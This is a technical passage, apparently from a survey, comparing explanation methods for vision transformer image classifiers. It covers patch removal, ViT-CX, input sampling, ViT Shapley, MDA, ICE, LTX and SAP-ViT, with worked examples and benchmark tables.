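Masking a patch before the softmax redistributes its attention weight among the remaining tokens. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax leaves the attending token with a third of the usual total, which never happens in an ordinary run. When the patch is masked before the softmax in every layer, no other token attends to it, so none of its content can reach the class token. Dropping tokens also reduces computation. With 98 patches and the class token, each attention matrix has 9,801 entries, compared with 38,809 for all 196 patches and the class token.

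Researchers disagree about whether an ordinary model can handle missing tokens without further training. Jain's group retrained a vision transformer with half of its tokens dropped at random and found that removing patches flipped its predictions about as often as the original model's. They concluded that retraining is unnecessary. The ViT Shapley paper instead measured the KL divergence between a model's predictions for the full image and for the image with patches removed, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Most removal techniques kept the divergence low when fewer than a quarter of the patches were missing. Beyond that, it kept growing for models without extra training as more patches were removed.

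Both findings could be right, since probabilities can shift a lot before the top class changes. But removal methods use the probabilities, so the KL result seems more relevant to them.

The ViT Shapley paper's solution is to fine-tune a copy of the classifier. The copy receives a random selection of patches and learns to match the original's prediction for the whole image. Ideally, its output equals the average of the original's predictions over all images that share the visible patches. After this training, setting patches to zero worked about as well as attention masking, so training with missing patches seems to matter more than how they are removed. However, the explanation now describes the copy, and Jain and colleagues point out that what holds for a retrained model may not hold for the original. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) leaves the model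 unchanged and applies a linear correction to its class scores, which takes less computation.

### ViT-CX

There are about 10⁵⁹ ways to choose which of 196 patches to keep, so every removal method has to try a small sample. ViT-CX, Xie and colleagues' method, picks it using the patch embeddings, whose content attention weights ignore. For ViT-B/16, the procedure is:

1. **Masks.** Take the 196 patch embeddings from layer 12. Each of their 768 dimensions gives one number per patch, or a 14×14 grid. Enlarge each grid to the size of the image and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.
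2. **Clustering.** Merge similar masks. On average, 63 remain.
3. **Scoring.** Multiply the image by each mask, add faint noise where the mask is dark, and record the class probability. Then add back whatever probability the same noise costs on the unmasked image.
4. **Map.** For each pixel, add up the scores of the masks, weighted by the pixel's value in each mask, and divide by the pixel's average value over all masks.

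The classifier never uses the embeddings in step 1, but that does no harm because they only help choose what to hide, and step 3 measures the effect. Despite its emphasis on the transformer's structure, ViT-CX darkens pixels rather than dropping tokens, which is why it needs the noise. Darkening pixels also lets it work on Swin, a vision transformer that has no class token and merges patches as it processes the image.

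The division in step 4 matters most for overdetermined images, where nearly all masks score close to 1 and an uncorrected map mostly shows how often each patch was visible. Suppose patch P is visible in three masks that each score 0.9, and patch Q in one mask that scores 1.0. Adding the scores gives P 2.7 and Q 1.0, mainly because P was visible more often. Dividing each total by the number of masks that showed the patch gives 0.9 and 1.0.

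Xie and colleagues removed one component at a time on DeiT-B:

| Version | Masks | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-CX | 70 | 0.211 | 0.802 | 86.9% |
| No clustering | 768 | 0.232 | 0.810 | 85.5% |
| No noise | 70 | 0.281 | 0.742 | 77.8% |
| No division by coverage | 70 | 0.303 | 0.727 | 74.4% |
| Random masks | 5,000 | 0.323 | 0.734 | 75.1% |

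The 70 masks from the embeddings did far better than 5,000 random ones. This suggests that the embeddings are a good guide for choosing masks, but it also means that the map depends heavily on which masks one tries.

### Transformer Input Sampling

Transformer Input Sampling, from Englebert and colleagues, combines embedding-based masks with dropped tokens. It collects the patch embeddings from all 12 layers, which gives 9,216 numbers per patch, and clusters those dimensions into 1,024 groups. Each group's average assigns one value to every patch. The method keeps the 98 patches with the highest values, drops the other 98 and runs the model. A patch's score is the average class probability over the masks that kept it:

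score of patch i = Σⱼ wⱼMᵢⱼ / Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ

wⱼ is the class probability with mask j, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if mask j keeps patch i and 0 otherwise.

Take four patches and four masks that each keep two:

| Mask | Class probability | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | – | – |
| {a, c} | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 0.6 | – |
| {c, d} | 0.1 | – | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| {b, d} | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
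| Average | 0.525 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Patch a has the highest score. Patch d still gets 0.30, mostly because it appeared with b in a mask that scored 0.5. A patch's score therefore isn't the amount by which the probability would fall without it. It makes more sense to compare the scores with the overall average of 0.525, which a and b exceed but c and d don't.

The sample leaves out two pairs, {a, d} and {b, c}. If those scored 0.2 and 0.8, including them would change the averages for a and b to 0.57 and 0.73, and b would rank first. With 196 patches, 1,024 masks cover only a tiny fraction of the possible masks. Englebert and colleagues found that 128 masks gave good results and that using more than 1,024 helped little. This suggests that 1,024 masks are enough, but it doesn't show that choosing them differently would give the same map.

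They compared the method with others on 5,000 ImageNet images. These are the results for ViT-Base, with the mean colour as filler in the insertion and deletion tests:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Input Sampling | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.823 |
| Bidirectional Transformers | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.855 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.753 |
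| Transition Attention Maps | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.737 |
| Relevance rule | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.768 |
| Rollout | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.127 |

Bidirectional Transformers is an attention method that weights the heads and multiplies the result by integrated gradients. Input sampling and RISE got different results even though both average the model's output over masks and RISE used about four times as many. RISE paints over random regions, while input sampling drops tokens and chooses its masks better, so either difference or both could explain the gap. Integrated gradients alone did better on deletion.

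I wouldn't conclude much from rollout's pointing score of 0.127, because Xie and colleagues measured 0.609 for rollout on the same type of model. The implementation or the choice of images must make a large difference.

Input sampling uses probabilities after the softmax, so its map can highlight the background when the model gives the class being explained a very low probability. Like Cui and colleagues, Englebert's group had a "kite" photograph that the model classified as "bald eagle", here with a probability of 0.998. The map for "bald eagle" highlighted the bird, while the map for "kite" highlighted the background. One likely reason is that the probabilities must sum to one, so hiding the bird lowers the probability of "bald eagle" and leaves more for the other classes. Using the class scores before the softmax made the "kite" map highlight the bird, but also made the method less class-specific.

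### Shapley values

Shapley values average a patch's effect over every possible set of the other patches, instead of an arbitrary sample of masks. The effect is how much the class probability rises when the patch is added to a set. The calculation averages these rises over all sets of the same size, then averages the results over the sizes from 0 to 195. Leave-one-out measures only the rise when all 195 other patches are present, which has 1/196 of the weight in the Shapley value.

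In the example where either a or b is enough on its own, adding a to an empty image raises the probability by 0.9, and adding it when b is already there raises it by 0. The Shapley value of a is the average, 0.45, and b gets the same, so both patches now receive credit and the values add up to 0.9. But each patch would also get 0.45 if the model needed both to recognise the class. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two cases, giving each patch a score of 0 when either is enough and 0.9 when the model needs both.

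Computing exact Shapley values for 196 patches is infeasible, and the ViT Shapley paper found that KernelSHAP, a common approximation, needs more than 100,000 model runs per image to converge. ViT Shapley trains a second vision transformer, the explainer, to produce the values in a single run. At each training step, the explainer gets an image and the fine-tuned classifier gets a random subset of its patches. The explainer's scores for those patches should add up to the classifier's probability given the subset minus its probability given no patches. Training penalises the squared error and samples subsets in proportions that make the exact Shapley values minimise it, so those values never have to be computed.

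The paper proves that the explainer's average error is at most √(2H × (L − L*)), where L is its training loss, L* is the loss that exact values would give, and H is about 5.9 for 196 patches. Because L* is generally unknown, the bound justifies the training objective but can't guarantee the accuracy of any particular map. In experiments, the explainer was about as accurate as KernelSHAP was after 120,000 runs.

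The tests used ImageNette and MURA, a set of X-rays that doctors had labelled normal or abnormal:

| Method | ImageNette insertion | ImageNette deletion | MURA insertion | MURA deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 |
| Relevance rule | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.551 |
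| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |

ViT Shapley led throughout, by the widest margin on the X-rays, where random removal hurt the classifier more. It also did well on classes that the image doesn't show, with an insertion score of 0.093, compared with 0.023 for RISE and 0.005 for a random order.

Xie and colleagues object that training the explainer takes a lot of computation, and say this is why it was tested only on small datasets. They also object that the explainer is a black box. A learned explainer can be wrong about an unusual image without anyone noticing, whereas a mask method at least reports probabilities that the classifier produced.

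### Finding the smallest sufficient set

*Vision DiffMask* (Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, 2023) also trains an explainer, but its goal is to hide as many patches as possible while keeping the model's predictions almost the same. Small networks called gates take in the patch vectors at 14 points, twice before the first layer and once after each of the 12 layers. Each gate gives every patch a value between 0 and 1, and multiplying each patch's values across the gates gives the mask. Training minimises the number of visible patches, subject to a limit on the KL divergence between the original and masked predictions. Hidden patches are replaced with a learned filler because a vision transformer would treat black patches as information.

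The result is close to a yes-or-no answer for each patch. Because the training preserves the probabilities of all classes, the map covers every prominent object and doesn't explain any one class.

Nalmpantis and colleagues tested Vision DiffMask on a vision transformer trained to count the red squares in a 3×3 grid of coloured squares, which the transformer did perfectly. The model could count the red squares, or count the others and subtract from nine, so a correct map should mark one group or the other. Vision DiffMask did so consistently, while rollout, Grad-CAM and Chefer and colleagues' method sometimes failed. But because either group is enough to work out the answer, a map that marks the red squares shows only that they're sufficient, and the model may still have counted the others.

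On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Vision DiffMask did better than Chefer and colleagues' method on negative perturbation (21.8 against 17.1, higher is better) but worse on positive perturbation (12.9 against 9.8, lower is better). Vision DiffMask identifies patches the model doesn't need, but it hardly ranks the patches it keeps.

### Optimising for the test itself

Unsurprisingly, removal methods tend to do well on removal tests. Input sampling gives a patch a high score if the class probability is high when that patch is visible and much of the image is missing. The insertion test also measures class probability with much of the image missing. The ViT Shapley paper acknowledges this relationship. It also used the same fine-tuned classifier to train its explainer and run the tests, which gives ViT Shapley a further advantage over attention-based methods.

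*Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers* (Walker, Jha and Ewetz, 2025) builds the map directly from the tests. Its method, MDA, starts with a blurred image, tries restoring each patch, and keeps the one that raises the class probability most. It repeats this until the probability reaches 90% of its value for the original image, which took about 48 patches on average for ViT-B/16. MDA ranks these patches as the most important, in the order it restored them.

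For the remaining patches, MDA starts from a black image and repeatedly adds the patch that leaves the probability lowest. It gives the lowest ranks to the patches it adds first. Working backwards avoids the problem of overdetermination, because removing one good patch from a complete image often changes nothing. MDA then sets the sizes of the scores so that their running total follows the probability curve as closely as the order allows.

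A full search over 196 patches would take about 19,000 model runs. MDA uses the map from Bidirectional Transformers to limit each step to 28 candidates, which brings the total down to 5,500 at most. Walker and colleagues timed the methods on ViT-B/16 and scored them on 5,000 ImageNet images:

| Method | Seconds per image | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance rule | 0.05 | 0.741 | 0.232 | 0.508 |
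| Transition Attention Maps | 0.23 | 0.748 | 0.228 | 0.520 |
| ViT-CX | 0.52 | 0.722 | 0.236 | 0.486 |
| Transformer Input Sampling | 1.10 | 0.761 | 0.196 | 0.565 |
| MDA | 13.34 | 0.856 | 0.232 | 0.624 |

Input sampling takes about 20 times as long as the relevance rule, and MDA over 250 times as long. Both are practical for studying a few images but too slow for a camera in a car. Gradient methods, including LibraGrad's repaired versions, usually need far fewer passes.

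ViT-CX comes last in this table, although it did much better than Transition Attention Maps in Xie and colleagues' own tests on ViT-B. It also beat Transition Attention Maps on two other models in Walker's comparison, so its ranking depends on the model and probably on the details of the test.

MDA's insertion score is no evidence that its maps are better explanations, since the method searched for the order with a high insertion score. It's more useful as a reference point, because it shows how much room the other methods leave. Even so, MDA lost to input sampling on deletion. Walker and colleagues explored the reason on 100 images by optimising for one test at a time:

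| MDA optimised for | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion only | 0.888 | 0.501 |
| Deletion only | 0.710 | 0.151 |
| Both | 0.864 | 0.259 |

The best order for inserting patches does very poorly for deleting them. Overdetermination would produce this pattern, because a few patches can be enough to raise the class probability quickly, but other patches can still support the prediction after those few are deleted. To do well on deletion, an order has to break up every sufficient set of patches, whereas finding one such set is enough for insertion. The two tests also used different fillers, blur for insertion and black for deletion, and Walker's group found that the best order also depends on the filler.

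Walker and colleagues argue that MDA also outperforms other methods on tests it didn't optimise for. On a model with 32×32 patches, it scored 0.789 on negative perturbation, compared with 0.741 for input sampling. But negative perturbation is also a removal test, with accuracy measured instead of probability. The comparison with object outlines is more independent, and MDA reached an IoU of 0.702 on it, against 0.653 for the next best method. However, MDA has a setting that controls how much of the object its maps cover, and Walker and colleagues chose that setting using the scores on this same test.

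Retraining partly avoids the circularity. One removes the patches that a map ranks highest from all the images, trains a new classifier on what is left and measures how much accuracy falls. The ViT Shapley paper reports this test, in which several simpler methods beat ViT Shapley. The paper's explanation is that ViT Shapley's deleted patches revealed the position and shape of the object, which the new classifier could learn to recognise. Dropping tokens doesn't prevent this, because the remaining tokens still carry their position embeddings. When the classifier was retrained without position embeddings, ViT Shapley's deletions reduced accuracy fastest, at least while few patches were deleted.

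## Classifying each patch from its output embedding

ViT-CX and Transformer Input Sampling use patch embeddings to choose what to hide, then run the model again to find out what mattered. Choi and colleagues bypass attention and classify each patch directly from its output embedding, assuming that the embedding still describes that patch. They label a patch "background" if it doesn't determine the image's class.

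ICE, short for "I Can visualize Everything", starts from the end of the computation, with each patch's output embedding, so it doesn't have to trace anything back through residual connections, MLPs or negative values. However, an ordinary vision transformer never uses these embeddings for its decision.

### Earlier patch classifiers

Gao, Wan and colleagues (2021) had already classified images from patch embeddings in *TS-CAM*, though their aim was to draw boxes around objects after training only on class labels. They replaced the classifier of DeiT-S, the small version of DeiT, with a convolution that turns the grid of patch embeddings into one map per class. The average of a map over all patches is the image's score for that class. TS-CAM then multiplies the map by the class token's attention, averaged over all heads and layers.

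The multiplication turned out to be essential. These are the shares of images for which the predicted class was right and the predicted box had an IoU above 50% with a true one:

| Map | Birds (CUB-200-2011) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Patch class map alone | 17.7% | 34.9% |
| Attention alone | 58.9% | 43.0% |
| Both multiplied | 71.3% | 53.4% |

Gao and colleagues attribute the poor patch maps to the similarity of the embeddings, which makes it hard to tell an object from its background. The training objective doesn't help either. The average score for "dog" is 1.25 whether two patches score 2.5 and two score 0, or all four score 1.25. The loss is the same in both cases, so training doesn't favour the map that singles out the dog.

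Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, needed no training at all. They applied a model's own classifier to each patch token as if it were the class token. The classifier is a matrix E with one row per class, and all tokens have the same length, so E·x gives a score for every class from any token x after any layer. They measured how well the correct class stood out:

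identifiability = 1 − position of the correct class ÷ number of classes

Positions count from 0, so a correct class that ranks 51st out of 1,000 has position 50 and an identifiability of 0.95. After the last layer of ViT-B/16, the correct class ranked first for 67% of patch tokens.

This supports Choi's premise that one can classify the embeddings, but a map of the resulting labels would mark much of the background as the object's class. In ViT-B/32, which uses 32×32 patches, the correct class ranked first for 72% of the patches on the object and 56% of those outside it. The standard classifier also lacks a "none of these" option, which ICE adds.

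### How ICE labels patches

ICE starts from a pretrained vision transformer, usually DeiT-S, and labels an image as follows:

1. Run the image through the transformer and keep the output embedding of every patch. Ignore the class token's.
2. Put each embedding through the same small MLP, which outputs a score for every class and one for background. For ImageNet that makes 1,001 scores per patch.
3. Apply instance normalisation, which puts the patches' scores on a common scale.
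4. Label each patch with its highest-scoring class, or with "background".

These labels are the explanation, so there is no threshold to set or attention head to choose. ICE trains with only ImageNet's class labels, without outlines or boxes, so it has to learn which patches are background without any labeled examples of background. It does this with two opposing losses, a scheme Choi's group call adversarial normalization.

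The background loss treats every patch as background. It averages the scores of all patches, multiplies the average by a background scale α and compares the result with the answer "background". The class loss leaves out the patches that ICE currently labels as background, averages the rest and compares the result with the image's label:

L_bg = CE(background, α × average over all patches)

L_class = CE(image's class, average over patches not labelled background)

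L = λ × L_class + (1 − λ) × L_bg

CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the right answer. Choi and colleagues use α = 0.5 and λ = 0.975. The MLP starts with random weights and at first labels most patches as background, then gives more patches a class label as training continues.

The full method, ICE, trains all the transformer's weights along with the MLP. A second version, ICE-f, freezes the transformer and trains only the MLP's two layers, with λ = 0.99.

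### The losses on four patches

Suppose an image with the label "dog" has four patches, and ignore the normalisation:

| Patch | Dog | Cat | Background | Current label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | dog |
| P2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | dog |
| P3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | background |
| P4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | background |

P1 and P2 remain, and their average is (2.5, 0.5, 1). Softmax gives "dog" a probability of 0.736, so the class loss is −ln 0.736 = 0.31.

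The average over all four patches is (1.25, 0.5, 1.75), which the background scale halves to (0.625, 0.25, 0.875). "Background" now has a probability of 0.432, so the background loss is 0.84. The total loss is 0.975 × 0.31 + 0.025 × 0.84 = 0.32.

Without the halving, the background loss would be 0.64. The difference is proportionally much larger when the background score is much higher than the others. For average scores of (0, 0, 8), the loss is 0.036 with the halving and 0.0007 without it. Choi's group added the scale because most patches in a typical image show background, and they found the loss otherwise became too small to have an effect. Removing the scale lowered mean IoU on ImageNet-Segmentation from 67.94 to 45.36, and giving the two losses equal weight instead lowered it to 57.59.

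In the example, the class loss pushes down the background scores of P1 and P2 about 45 times as hard as the background loss pushes them up. P3 and P4 don't enter the class loss, so only the background loss acts on them directly, pushing them weakly towards background.

The class loss also pushes every surviving patch towards "dog", whatever it shows. If P2 were a patch of grass, the MLP would still learn from this image to call it "dog". Training on other images presumably corrects this mistake, because grass also appears in photographs of cows, tractors and golf balls, and "background" is the only label that fits it consistently. Scenery that nearly always accompanies a single class wouldn't get the same correction.

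### Results against outlines and boxes

On ImageNet-Segmentation, Choi and colleagues compared ICE with earlier maps for four models. AugReg models are vision transformers trained with stronger data augmentation and regularisation, and RobustViT fine-tunes a model so that its relevance maps favour the foreground. The scores are mean IoU:

| Model | Rollout | Relevance rule | RobustViT | ICE-f | ICE |
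|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 47.85 | 60.60 | 64.00 | 62.12 | 67.94 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 52.50 | 60.64 | 63.67 | 65.09 | 67.58 |
| AugReg-S | 48.90 | 63.60 | 67.70 | 66.67 | 68.37 |
| AugReg-Tiny | 55.56 | 59.24 | 61.83 | 61.28 | 65.91 |

ICE scores highest on every model, although its lead on AugReg-S is under a point. The ICE-f results are better evidence for the premise, because the transformer is frozen and a two-layer MLP still separates objects from background better than the relevance rule on all four models. The embeddings must therefore already contain the information needed to separate them. Retraining adds another 2 to 6 points.

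ICE can also find objects of classes it never trained on, since it only has to decide whether a patch is background. On PASCAL VOC12 its Jaccard similarity was 41.32, compared with 40.30 for the best DINO head, 34.85 for ICE-f and 23.17 for DeiT-S's attention at its best setting. The narrow lead over DINO depends on the threshold used to turn attention into a mask. Choi's group tried 0.8 and 0.9, whereas the DINO paper's threshold of 60% gave 45.9 for a model of the same size.

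On the bird photographs, ICE put the box in the right place for 92.5% of images when the class was known, compared with 87.7% for TS-CAM. But it named the species correctly for only 76.9%, compared with 80.3% for TS-CAM. It also has trouble with closely related classes, and tended to give all the patches the same label when the choice was between "tusker", "African elephant" and "Indian elephant".

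### Whose decision the labels explain

The map explains ICE's own classification fairly directly, because the class score is an average over the patches that keep a class label. But training ICE changes all of DeiT-S's weights, and the prediction no longer comes from the class token, so the labels don't show which patches the original DeiT-S relied on.

ICE-f keeps the original weights fixed, so it is a kind of probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal vectors to find out what information they contain. The network itself may not use that information, and DeiT-S does not use the vectors that ICE-f takes as input.

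Vilas and colleagues tested whether probes reveal what a network uses. They trained linear probes for every token position and layer of ViT-B/32, then removed patches in order of how well the probes identified the class from them. In some inner layers, the probes identified the class more accurately than the network's own classifier, but their scores didn't significantly predict which patches mattered to the decision. To map the decision, Vilas and colleagues used the class token rather than their own patch labels. They projected the token after each layer, took the gradient of its loss with respect to its attention weights and added up the results across layers. In removal tests, this did about as well as the relevance rule.

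Choi's main paper reports no deletion or insertion test. The closest experiment measured speed and used ICE to choose which patches to discard inside DeiT-S after layers 4, 7 and 10. At a keep rate of 70%, the model processed 44% more images per second, and its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 79.3%.

DeiT-S evidently didn't need the discarded patches, but it had trained for 30 epochs while patches were being discarded, so it had plenty of time to adapt. EViT, an existing method for discarding patches, reached almost the same accuracy (79.27% against 79.34%) and ran faster. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that ICE's labels are unusually good at identifying which patches DeiT-S needs.

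### Reading patches with the model's own classifier

One can avoid training a probe by using Vilas's projection, but whether that gives a sensible map depends on the model. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, applied it to 25 vision transformer classifiers. For most of them they used the layer before the last, because training sends no signal to the last layer's patch tokens. They then counted the images in which patches on the object scored higher for the correct class, on average, than patches outside it:

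| Model | Images with the object scoring higher |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% |
| DeiT-B | 92.2% |
| DINOv2-L | 63.5% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with sharpness-aware minimisation | 6.4% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 4.1% |
| DeiT-S | 1.4% |

The share was above 90% for 17 of the 25. DeiT-S, the main model in the ICE experiments, had the lowest share. In nearly every image, its classifier gives the background patches a higher score for the object's class than it gives the patches on the object.

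This is compatible with ICE-f's good results on DeiT-S, because a consistent reversal separates object from background as well as the expected order does, and a trained MLP can learn to flip it. But it means that ICE-f's labels depend on the mapping the MLP learned, and DeiT-S's own classifier would label the same kind of vectors quite differently.

The reversal is no sign of a defective model either. Schaffer and colleagues proved that a small one-layer transformer can implement the best possible classifier with patch scores in either order. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose three patches hold evidence of 4, 1 and 1 for a class, and the patch with 4 shows the object. Attention adds α times the total of 6 to every token, and the classifier divides by α. The class token starts with no evidence, so its score is 6 for any α. A patch's score is 6 plus its own evidence divided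 by α:

| α | Class token | Object patch | Each background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| −1 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 100 | 6 | 6.04 | 6.01 |

The image gets exactly the same classification in all three rows, so a training loss that depends only on the class token can't favour the first row. The theorem doesn't explain why the order was reversed in DeiT-S but not in DeiT-B. When Schaffer's group trained small transformers on artificial images, the contrast between object and background had the largest influence on the order, but models trained on the same kind of data sometimes had opposite orders because of their random seeds alone.

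### Scoring patches for a frozen classifier

Barkan, Asher and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Explain*, also put a small network on every patch's output embedding, but they train it to explain a classifier that already exists. Their method, LTX, uses two networks. One is the frozen classifier. The other, the explainer, starts as a copy of it and is free to change. For ViT-B, a training step goes like this:

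1. The explainer turns each patch's output embedding into a score between 0 and 1.
2. LTX enlarges the scores to the size of the image and blends each pixel with a filler value, so that a pixel with score m becomes m × pixel + (1 − m) × filler. The filler is a single number that LTX also learns.
3. The frozen classifier processes the blended image.
4. An update to the explainer rewards it for preserving the class and penalises it for high scores.

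LTX's explainer predicts a score from each embedding, and LTX uses the frozen classifier's response to evaluate the scores, so it doesn't need to assume that an embedding describes its own patch. Vision DiffMask works similarly, but LTX also adapts the explainer to each image. It first trains the explainer on 1,000 photographs, one per class, and then for up to 25 more steps on the image being explained. Choosing a different class for those steps gives a different map.

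Barkan and colleagues report these results for ViT-B on ImageNet, with maps for the predicted class:

| Method | Positive perturbation (lower is better) | Negative perturbation (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 16.79 | 47.27 |
| Relevance rule | 17.03 | 54.16 | 14.20 | 48.58 |
| Simple rule | 17.32 | 54.61 | 14.37 | 48.96 |
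| LTX | 11.19 | 64.83 | 11.07 | 54.40 |

These gains are large, but some of them come from selecting for the test. As LTX adapts to an image, it keeps the version of the explainer that scores best on positive or negative perturbation. The first two columns therefore have the same problem as MDA's insertion score. For deletion and insertion, Barkan's group used the version selected for positive perturbation, which is a closely related test. LTX also depends on how the classifier reacts to filler, as other painting methods do. Unlike ICE, however, it is linked to the behaviour of an existing classifier.

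### SAP-ViT

If the classifier in use makes its decision by adding up patches, there is no separate model for the map to misrepresent. Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026), in *SAP-ViT*, built such a classifier for medical images. The class token still takes part in the transformer's layers, but the prediction comes only from the patches' output embeddings. A small MLP gives each embedding a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The model then adds up the weighted embeddings and applies a linear classifier. Because that last step is linear, each class score splits exactly into one term per patch:

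class score = b + Σᵢ αᵢ (w · eᵢ)

αᵢ is the patch's weight, eᵢ its output embedding, w the classifier's weights for the class and b a constant. For three patches this might give:

| Patch | Weight αᵢ | w · eᵢ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.7 | 2 | 1.4 |
| P2 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 |
| P3 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 |

The contributions add up to 1.6, which is the class score without the constant. They are exact and specific to the class, and they can be negative.

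The training loss also includes the entropy of the weights, which is high when they are spread evenly across patches. The weights in the table have an entropy of 0.80, compared with 1.10 for three equal weights. Penalising entropy makes the model rely on fewer patches, so its maps are easier to read.

The contributions belong to output embeddings, though, which can hold content from anywhere in the image. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a step they call input-space back-mapping. With the classifier frozen, they train a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. For each patch, the network takes the initial token, from before the first layer, and the output embedding, and produces a context vector. It then rebuilds the output embedding from the initial token and the context vector, so the context vector should hold whatever the patch's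 own token doesn't supply. For each of the output patches with the largest weights, the method maps the cosine similarity between the context vector and the initial tokens of all patches, then adds up these maps.

This back-mapping has two weaknesses. First, the context vectors aren't directly comparable with the initial tokens, so Zhang's group add an alignment loss that pulls each patch's context vector, after a learned projection, towards that patch's initial token. Second, the context vector was supposed to capture information from other patches, but the network could satisfy the alignment loss by copying the initial token. The map would then show which patches look like the chosen one rather than which patches contributed to its context vector. Zhang's group describe the result as an approximate association and make no causal claim for it.

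The other weakness is that the method selects patches by weight and ignores their contributions. If it selected two patches in the example, it would take P1 and P2, even though P2 counts against the class and P3 contributes more. The weights are also the same for every class, so the final map loses the decomposition's class-specificity.

SAP-ViT pays no price in accuracy on the four datasets in the paper. The last two columns give the insertion score minus the deletion score, where higher is better:

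| Dataset | Accuracy, standard ViT | Accuracy, SAP-ViT | SAP-ViT's map | Best other map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour MRI | 97.3% | 99.3% | 0.333 | 0.183 (rollout) |
| COVID chest X-ray | 92.9% | 95.5% | 0.228 | 0.143 (rollout) |
| Pneumonia chest X-ray | 88.8% | 90.9% | 0.130 | 0.248 (LIME) |
| Breast ultrasound | 78.0% | 87.8% | 0.171 | 0.163 (Grad-CAM) |

The large gain on ultrasound comes from a set of only 780 images, and the standard model's accuracy on that set varied a lot between runs. For pneumonia, Zhang's group suggest that the evidence is spread across the lungs and that the entropy penalty leaves some of it out.

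The map scores are hard to interpret because the other methods in the last column explain the standard ViT, so each score depends on both the model and the map. LIME had a better deletion score than SAP-ViT on all four datasets, and SAP-ViT's advantage comes from its insertion score. A model trained to rely on a few patches may simply recover its prediction sooner when patches are added back.

Removing the entropy penalty reduced the difference the most, to between −0.06 and 0.10. Removing the alignment loss reduced it from 0.333 to 0.087 on the MRI scans, but by less than 0.03 on the other datasets. The paper doesn't compare back-mapping with plotting each contribution at its patch's position, so it is unclear whether the extra network improves the map.

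### Limiting what patches can exchange

*From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) restricts the mixing during training instead of trying to undo it afterwards. The model is a ViT-Tiny with 12 layers of three attention heads each. It averages the patches' output embeddings and applies a linear classifier, so each patch in effect contributes its own class scores.

Every attention head sends its updates to the patches through an information bottleneck. An encoder turns each update into a normal distribution, the model draws a random sample from it, and a decoder converts the sample back into an update. If the distribution is the same fixed normal distribution for every patch, the sample carries no information. The further it departs from that fixed distribution, the more information gets through. The training loss penalizes this departure with weight β, so raising β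 moves the model from ordinary attention towards processing each patch independently.

With attention removed, each output embedding contains nothing from other patches, so each patch's vote depends on that patch alone. This model reached 69.2% accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, which is 9 points below the 78.2% of an unmodified ViT-Tiny. Allowing about one nat (1.4 bits) of communication between patches for every ten patches raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points, and one nat per patch added about 2 more. Even with β set to 0, the bottlenecks lowered accuracy by up to about a point.

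The local votes are exact, but they vary widely within an image. Murphy measured this variety by the effective number of classes, 1/Σp², where p is the share of patches voting for each class. If half the patches vote "dog", a quarter "cat" and a quarter "fox", the effective number is 2.7. Without attention, it often exceeded 50 for a single image, and the votes were also more extreme. As β fell, the patches agreed more. So when an ordinary model labels nearly all of a dog's patches "dog", part of that agreement comes from information that attention has spread among them.

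At the highest penalty, β = 10, only one of the 36 heads still sent useful information, compared with four at β = 4 and all 36 at β = 0.01. The remaining head appeared to signal whether a patch resembles others in the same image. To test this, Murphy copied a patch to 4, 16 and then 64 other places in its image, and the head's message shifted further each time. Models trained from three different random seeds all developed a head of this kind.

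The bottlenecks also measure how much information each patch received, which gives a second map to go with the map of votes. In the β = 10 model, 99% of patches received less than half a nat from the active head, so their votes depend almost entirely on their own pixels.

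## Whether a patch's embedding still describes that patch

A last-layer attention map shows the attention weight on token k at the position of patch k. ICE uses token k's output embedding to label patch k. Both methods assume that token k still represents patch k after every layer has mixed information between the tokens, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

A token can retain some information about its own patch and still be a poor guide to it. For example, the token for a patch of grass may encode both the grass's colour and information about a dog elsewhere in the picture, while the class token uses only the information about the dog.

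TS-CAM and Vilas's class projections assume that a patch's embedding still describes that patch, and AGCAM and Chefer's two rules largely do too. Rollout accounts for mixing between patches but estimates it from attention weights alone. AttnLRP doesn't need the assumption, and neither do methods that remove patches before the first layer, even those that use embeddings to choose their masks. Zhang and colleagues added a back-mapping step to SAP-ViT to deal with the mixing.

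### Evidence that tokens stay local

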